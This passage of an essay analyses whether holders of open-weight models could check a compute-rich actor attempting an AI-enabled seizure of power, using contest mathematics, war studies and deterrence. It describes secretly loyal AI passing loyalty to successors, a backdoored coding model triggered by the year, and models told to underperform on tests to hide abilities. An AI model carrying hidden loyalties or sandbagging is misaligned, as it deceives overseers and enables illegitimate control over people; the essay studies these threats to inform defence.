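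Police can seize a server even if its user owns it. In June 2021 Hong Kong police raided the newspaper *Apple Daily*, seized journalists' computers and froze its companies' accounts. The paper printed its last edition a week later. With its accounts frozen, it couldn't have paid for rented compute either.

| What the hostile actor cuts | Owned server | Rented server | Public service | Volunteer pool |
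|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | Unaffected | Stops until the holder finds another host | Unaffected unless the government is the hostile actor | Mostly unaffected |
| Supply of new chips | Keeps running but can't grow | Keeps running, probably at a higher price | Keeps running but can't grow | Keeps running but can't grow |
| Internet links | Works inside the building | Out of reach | Out of reach from most places | Chains stop, but members with whole models can work alone |
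| Electricity | Runs on a generator | Unaffected if the host is elsewhere | Runs while its backup supply lasts | Loses members in the affected area |
| Bank accounts | Keeps running for a while | Stops when the bill falls due | Unaffected if use is free | Unaffected if members volunteer |
| Hardware, by police seizure | Lost | Safe if the host is abroad | Already in the state's hands if the state runs it | Hard to seize completely |

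No option in the table survives everything, but their weaknesses differ enough to make a mixture worthwhile. A coalition could keep a few servers of its own for sensitive material, rent capacity in two or three countries that are unlikely to act together, and use volunteers for bulk work on public documents. It would have to arrange this before a crisis, since even Parler, with money and millions of users, needed a month to move.

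The weights are the easiest part to protect. Ergo's default file fits on one portable drive, so a member that loses its server needs only a copy from a friend and time on someone else's GPUs.

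## Whether a check must match the stronger side's compute

A coalition that has kept its weights, servers and suppliers safe may still have only a thousandth of its rival's chips. How much that matters depends on what the rival is trying to do. A check that stops a company from raising its prices may be useless against an AI-enabled power grab, in which a small group illegitimately seizes political control by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters.

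### Three routes to a seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems can do these jobs, a leader no longer has to keep anyone's support. The researchers had in mind AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. They acknowledged that this was far beyond the systems of April 2025.

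The first route is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. During a crisis, a government might buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. If that leader then ordered them to surround the parliament, there would be no human soldiers to refuse.

Loyalty can also be hidden. The head of an AI company could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him and tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would make its successor secretly loyal to him too, and so on, until an army bought equipment that ran on one of these models.

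The remaining route is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If only a few people can use the best AI, they can design weapons, break into military systems or look for gaps in a constitution with help that nobody else has. They may not need to control the whole army, because, as the researchers pointed out, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

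The researchers thought a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everybody had these capabilities, because others could keep the group in check. This is the best support their work offers for sharing models. But they also estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, which few people with the weights could match.

### What weight holders could do about each route

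If an army plans to use AI that obeys one leader, weight holders can do the most about it before the AI is deployed. One copy of a model can read the purchase contracts and rules of command. If the army builds its system on an open-weight model, outsiders can also give the same model invented orders, some of them illegal, and count how often it obeys. A thousand tests of 20,000 tokens each would cost at most $54 at Ergo's cheapest hosted price. The army would probably fine-tune the model, though, so the tests would show only how it behaved before fine-tuning. After deployment, a newspaper story about the command rules helps only if a legislature, a court or another part of the army can still act on it.

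Open weights are more useful against hidden loyalties. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The company's researchers later found that they could usually tell from such a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, when it was about to misbehave. Anyone with the weights can examine those numbers, but customers of a closed model don't have that access. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and the method may work less well against someone trying to evade it.

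Without a method of this kind, extra compute hardly helps. If a phrase of twelve random letters activates the loyalty, there are about 95 million billion phrases to try. A coalition that tried a million a day would need about 260 million years to try them all, and an auditor with a thousand times the compute would need 260,000 years. Forethought also warned that auditors might have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. Publishing the weights gives auditors access to the internals, but developers disclose their training data much less often than they did in 2022.

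Relying on one shared model also carries a risk of its own. The researchers advised governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. If each of five suppliers has a 5% chance of selling a secretly loyal system, independently of the others, the chance that most of the army's systems are compromised is about 0.1%. With a single supplier it is 5%. But if all five build on the same open weights and the loyalty is in those weights, the chance is 5% again. (Using more suppliers does raise the chance that at least one is compromised, to about 23%, and a fifth of an army may be enough if the rest stays out of the way.)

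Sharing a model's weights ends exclusive access only until somebody privately trains a better model. The researchers feared that a few leaders could hide such a model's abilities, partly by telling it to do badly on tests. People with only the shared weights couldn't test the private model, so they would have to look for outside signs, such as chip purchases, electricity use and staff leaving because AI has replaced them. Automation makes detection harder still, because a laboratory without human researchers has no researchers who could blow the whistle.

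### Checks sorted by the compute they need

Some of these responses need a fixed amount of compute, and others need almost none. Only an open contest depends directly on the compute ratio R.

| Check | Compute the weaker side needs | What a thousandfold rival can do about it | What else the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing and publishing wrongdoing | Enough to read the evidence | Hide the evidence, or bury it in false records | Access to the facts, and an audience able to act |
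| Verifying a claim | Enough for a few careful attempts | Very little | A reliable test |
| Protecting one's own systems | Enough to search them thoroughly | Find flaws too costly for the defender to find | Quick repairs |
| Withholding labour, chips, electricity or obedience | Almost none | Replace whoever refuses | Being hard to replace |
| Going to court | Enough to prepare the case | Prepare a somewhat better case | Independent judges, and officials who enforce rulings |
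| Open contest for attention, customers or territory | As much as possible | Outspend the weaker side | Some advantage other than compute |

Protecting one's own systems takes a fixed amount of compute under the flaw-search model in the section on cyber attack, because a defender who has found nearly every flaw is almost as safe from a rich attacker as from a poor one.

Publishing may matter more during a coup than in an ordinary dispute. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied hundreds of coup attempts, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore have to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they try to seize radio stations. A newspaper that quickly shows they haven't can spoil the plan with very little compute. But AI soldiers loyal to one person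 wouldn't choose a side by who they expected to win, so the story would have much less effect on them.

### The mathematics of an open contest

In an open contest, one side's gain is the other's loss. Economists often describe such contests with a formula that the American economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study people who spend money competing for political favours. If two sides commit resources x and y to a prize that only one can win, the first side wins with probability

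x^m ÷ (x^m + y^m)

where m measures how decisive resources are. When m is 0, the contest is a coin toss whatever anyone spends. When m is 1, it works like a raffle, in which each side's chance is its share of the tickets. If the stronger side commits R times as much, the weaker side's chance is

1 ÷ (1 + R^m)

| Compute ratio | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 9% | 24% | 33% | 44% |
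| R = 100 | 1% | 9% | 20% | 39% |
| R = 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 33% |

A thousandfold disadvantage leaves the weaker side about a one-in-a-thousand chance when m is 1 and a one-in-three chance when m is 0.1. The value of m depends on the kind of contest. If readers pick stories at random from a feed, each side's share of attention equals its share of the stories, so m is 1 and a newsroom whose rivals publish a thousand times as many stories reaches about one reader in a thousand. If readers go straight to a newspaper they know by name, the number of rival stories hardly matters and m is close to 0.

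The exponent a in the formula W = q × N^a is one part of m. It determines how much more work the stronger side gets from its extra copies. The other part is how much that work affects the outcome. If the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of work is a ticket, m equals a. At R = 1,000 and a = 0.2, the coalition then wins about 20% of the time, or about 8% if the rival also has a private model three times as good.

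The number of times each side has to win also matters. If a plot must get past five independent obstacles, such as a court ruling, a budget vote and a general's consent, then at R = 1,000 and m = 0.3 the coalition has an 11% chance of stopping it at each one and a 45% chance of stopping it at least once. At m = 0.1 the overall chance is 87%. If the coalition had to win all five contests, its chance would be only 0.4% even at m = 0.1. Real obstacles aren't fully independent, because a plotter who gets past the court may find the general easier to persuade.

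All of these figures assume that the stronger side commits its whole advantage, which costs money. Tullock's formula can also show how much it would be worth spending. Say that m is 1, the coalition spends its entire budget B, and the prize is worth V to the rival. The rival does best by spending y to maximise V × y ÷ (B + y) − y, which gives

y = √(V × B) − B

and leaves the coalition a chance of 1 ÷ √(V ÷ B).

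| Value of the prize, as a multiple of the coalition's budget | Rival's best spending, as a multiple of the coalition's | Coalition's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 9 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% |

The rival uses its full thousandfold advantage only when the prize is worth about a million times the coalition's budget. For a coalition that spends $21 million a year, roughly what it costs to stay within a thousand to one of OpenAI's 2025 inference compute, that is $21 trillion. Few lawsuits or markets are worth that much, so a small party can do much better in them than R suggests, but control of a large country might be. An actor that already owns its chips also gives up only the income they would otherwise have earned. At October's rental price, renting as much compute as OpenAI was using in December 2025 would cost about $800 million for a week,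 a small sum for someone trying to take over a state.

### Lanchester's laws and what happened in real wars

If the contest turns into fighting, the ratio can matter even more than the raffle suggests. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, analyzed how numbers affect battles in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). In his account of ancient battles, men fought one against one, so extra men had to wait their turn. Under this "linear law", two equally good armies lose men at the same rate, so the difference between their sizes stays constant.

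With modern weapons, everyone can fire at once, so a side loses men in proportion to the number of its enemies. If A and B are the sizes of the two forces and k is the rate at which each fighter destroys enemies, then

dA/dt = −k × B and dB/dt = −k × A

Dividing one equation by the other shows that A² − B² stays constant, which is the square law. The table gives results under both laws for drones that run the same control model. Each battle continues until the smaller side has no drones left.

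| Battle | Larger side's losses, linear law | Larger side's losses, square law | Quality the smaller side needs to draw, linear law | Quality the smaller side needs to draw, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 drones against 100 | 100 | 27 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 100,000 drones against 100 | 100 | Less than one | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

Under the square law, a small force also does better if it can fight a larger one in parts. The 100 drones would destroy about 1,000 enemy drones if the enemy's were split into groups of ten and they could fight one group at a time. A ruler guarding every bridge and ministry would have to spread drones out like this, though they could regroup quickly. The law depends on the number of drones, so extra chips alone give no numerical advantage.

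Real battles often fit these laws poorly. An early study found that the 1945 battle between American and Japanese forces on Iwo Jima fitted the square law well, but later studies of daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes found that neither law fitted well. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that numerical superiority predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He thought that how armies used their troops mattered more.

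In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The weaker side won about 30% of them. If every ratio had been exactly five, m would be about 0.5, and the weaker side would have about a 3% chance at a thousand to one. Weaker sides won 55% of the wars after 1950, which no positive value of m can produce. Arreguín-Toft attributed many of these victories to strategy, such as fighting as guerrillas against a conventional army.

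These wars are a doubtful guide to AI. Weak sides tend to fight when they see some chance of success, so the count leaves out the ones that gave in. Many of the strong sides were also fighting abroad for a limited goal and went home as their losses grew. Someone seizing power in their own country has much more to lose by stopping. None of the studies covers an advantage close to a thousand to one in a resource as general as AI labour.

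### Deterring a stronger rival

A weak party can also avoid a contest by threatening to do more damage than victory is worth. French strategists called their nuclear policy deterrence of the strong by the weak. At the start of 2025 France had about 290 warheads and Russia had more than 4,000. France doesn't need to match that number. If each French warhead has a 2% chance of surviving a first strike and reaching its target, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one gets through, and on average about six do. Supporters of minimum deterrence argue that no gain is worth losing even one large city.

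The threat depends on each warhead's chance of getting through, which better technology can reduce. If AI helped Russia find submarines and intercept missiles, cutting that chance to 0.1%, at least one warhead would arrive only about 25% of the time. People have also long questioned whether a leader would retaliate, knowing that the enemy could then destroy the rest of the country.

Nuclear deterrence is a poor model for most holders of open weights. Newspapers and co-operatives have no nuclear weapons, and a government can't bomb its own capital to stop a coup. A private coalition able to threaten mass harm would itself be a danger of the kind Amodei feared in biology. A newsroom can use a milder form of deterrence by leaving its evidence with newspapers abroad, to be published if the police arrest its editors. This takes no compute, but it deters only a ruler who still needs someone's approval.

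In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that states already live under "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that seeks sole dominance through AI can have its project disabled by rivals. The rivals can start with spying and covert cyber attacks and, if those fail, attack the project's power supply or data centres. A rival needs far less compute to stop a project than to outcompete it.

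Critics, including researchers at RAND, have doubted that rivals would know when a project had become dangerous, or that sabotage would stop short of war. The proposal also suits training better than inference, because a large training run usually needs many chips working closely together, while a company can spread inference over many sites and switch requests between them. Cyber sabotage is also harder when the owner of a data centre can use its larger compute to find and repair its own security flaws first.

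Sabotage would be an even worse choice for a private coalition. It is a crime, it would cut off innocent customers, and it could give a would-be ruler the emergency he wanted. Forethought expected scrutiny of AI deployments to weaken in such a crisis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also did not intend their proposal as a case for open weights, since they wanted states to keep the most dangerous models out of terrorists' hands.

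### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, preferred to make attacks fail. In *d/acc* (2025), he argued for speeding up technology selectively, favouring tools for defence over tools for causing harm, and for developing the defensive tools in a decentralised and democratic way. A few months later he used this idea to criticise *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that can end with AI systems killing everyone by 2030.

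In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objected that the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay much as they are. He thought that none of its likely weapons, which were disease, hacking and persuasion, was sure to work. Against disease, he suggested that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, instant tests that prompt infected people to stay at home threefold, and stronger immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these estimates imply an 18-fold cut, just about enough to stop the spread of measles, which one person passes to 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Against persuasion, he wanted people to have AI systems on their own side, which open weights make much easier.

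A defence like this doesn't require matching the attacker's compute. Air filters work just as well when the attacker buys more chips, although the attacker might design a germ that the tests miss. Buterin's figures were rough guesses, and the filters would have to be in most buildings before an attack, which depends on factories and money.

A reader raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo had posted on the forum LessWrong. In the scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition, and they would invent the defences. If a defence stood in their way, they could fail to produce it or produce a bad one. The reader thought that Buterin's hopes required a world with many more independent powers. Open weights provide some of this independence, since a hospital could have its own copies of the model design a filter and check the design. Open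 weights would not help if the developer belonged to the hostile coalition and had hidden a loyalty to it in the weights.

### People who refuse to cooperate

Refusing to cooperate takes almost no compute, and it has stopped coups. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers answered with a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or drive out an occupier between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns drew more people, and soldiers and police were more likely to change sides when they might have to shoot at neighbours. Chenoweth has since found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010.

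AI workers would weaken this check, as Forethought argued, because a ruler could use them to replace strikers and even his own supporters. The compute-rich actor in the thousand-to-one example has 100,000 copies. If each copy matched a person at desk work hour for hour and worked all 168 hours of the week, the copies would replace 420,000 people on 40-hour weeks. If half a million government employees went on strike, 300,000 of them desk workers, the actor could replace all the desk workers. The coalition's 100 copies would not change the strikers' bargaining power, which depends on how much compute the ruler has, not on anything that weight holders can download.

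The other 200,000 strikers drive, guard, repair and nurse. Replacing them takes robots, which are still scarce, so manual workers will probably keep their leverage longer than office workers.

Suppliers can refuse too. An actor whose compute quadruples every year still needs to get three-quarters of the chips it expects to own a year from now. If chipmakers stopped selling to it while the coalition went on doubling its own compute every year, R would fall from 1,000 to 125 in three years instead of rising to 8,000. Electricity companies could limit the actor much faster by cutting off its power, unless it had its own power plants. But a chipmaker or power company may have its own reasons to sell, and the government could order it to.

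In *d/acc*, Buterin suggested that industrial AI hardware could be made to run only if three international bodies all approved it every week, and they could approve all of the machines or none. The aim was to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. If the coalition's machines were too small for the rule to cover, a 99% cut would reduce R from 1,000 to 10. Governments and chipmakers would have to agree to this beforehand, and the most powerful of them would give up the most.

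### Courts and other institutions

Amodei offered another answer in his August exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He thought that people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate fair and objective procedures. A court system can seem stuffy and elitist, he wrote, but it protects vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He thought institutions at their best spread power by giving it to ideas instead of people. His examples included SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and government tests that are stricter for the most advanced models than for those behind them.

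The contest formula helps explain how institutions might do this. If a court allows each side 50 pages and an hour to speak, a thousandfold advantage in compute can only improve those 50 pages and that hour. On some tasks, such as AISI's medical questions, extra compute helps very little. Campaign spending limits and one vote per person work similarly. Such rules lower m, which helps the weaker side most when R is very large.

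Baker's objection was about who writes and runs the rules. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, he thought that regulation inevitably concentrates power. TechFeed reported that David Sacks made the point by drawing on the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry obtains regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit, because the members of the public who would gain from better rules are scattered and unorganised, as Galbraith's housebuilders were.

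Exempting small companies answers part of this objection, because a rule that binds only the largest laboratories does little to help them exclude small rivals. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he conceded that large chains probably find such rules easier to follow. But restaurants are an easier case than AI laboratories, because no restaurant could take control of its regulator. Baker's remedy also has a gap. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic replied that even fully open models do not change who has the compute.

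Judges can't enforce rulings alone, a weakness neither man dwelt on. They depend on police, officials and soldiers to accept their rulings. Institutions therefore rely on the same obedience that strikers withhold, and AI loyal to one leader would deprive both of that leverage. The researchers at Forethought proposed that military and government AI refuse illegal orders, that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that legislatures hire people able to check the systems. They admitted that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but expected that nobody could remove others alone, such as terms of use that the supplier enforces through the software.

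*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, makes a similar argument about timing. It credits American freedom to checks and balances, since not every president was a saint or a genius, and calls for spreading AI's power from the start. It warns that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

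Weight holders can help such institutions for very little money. A parliamentary committee that had the weights an army actually uses could repeat the $54 test of illegal orders each time the army updated its system. If the committee had only the published model, it would have to trust the army's account of its changes.
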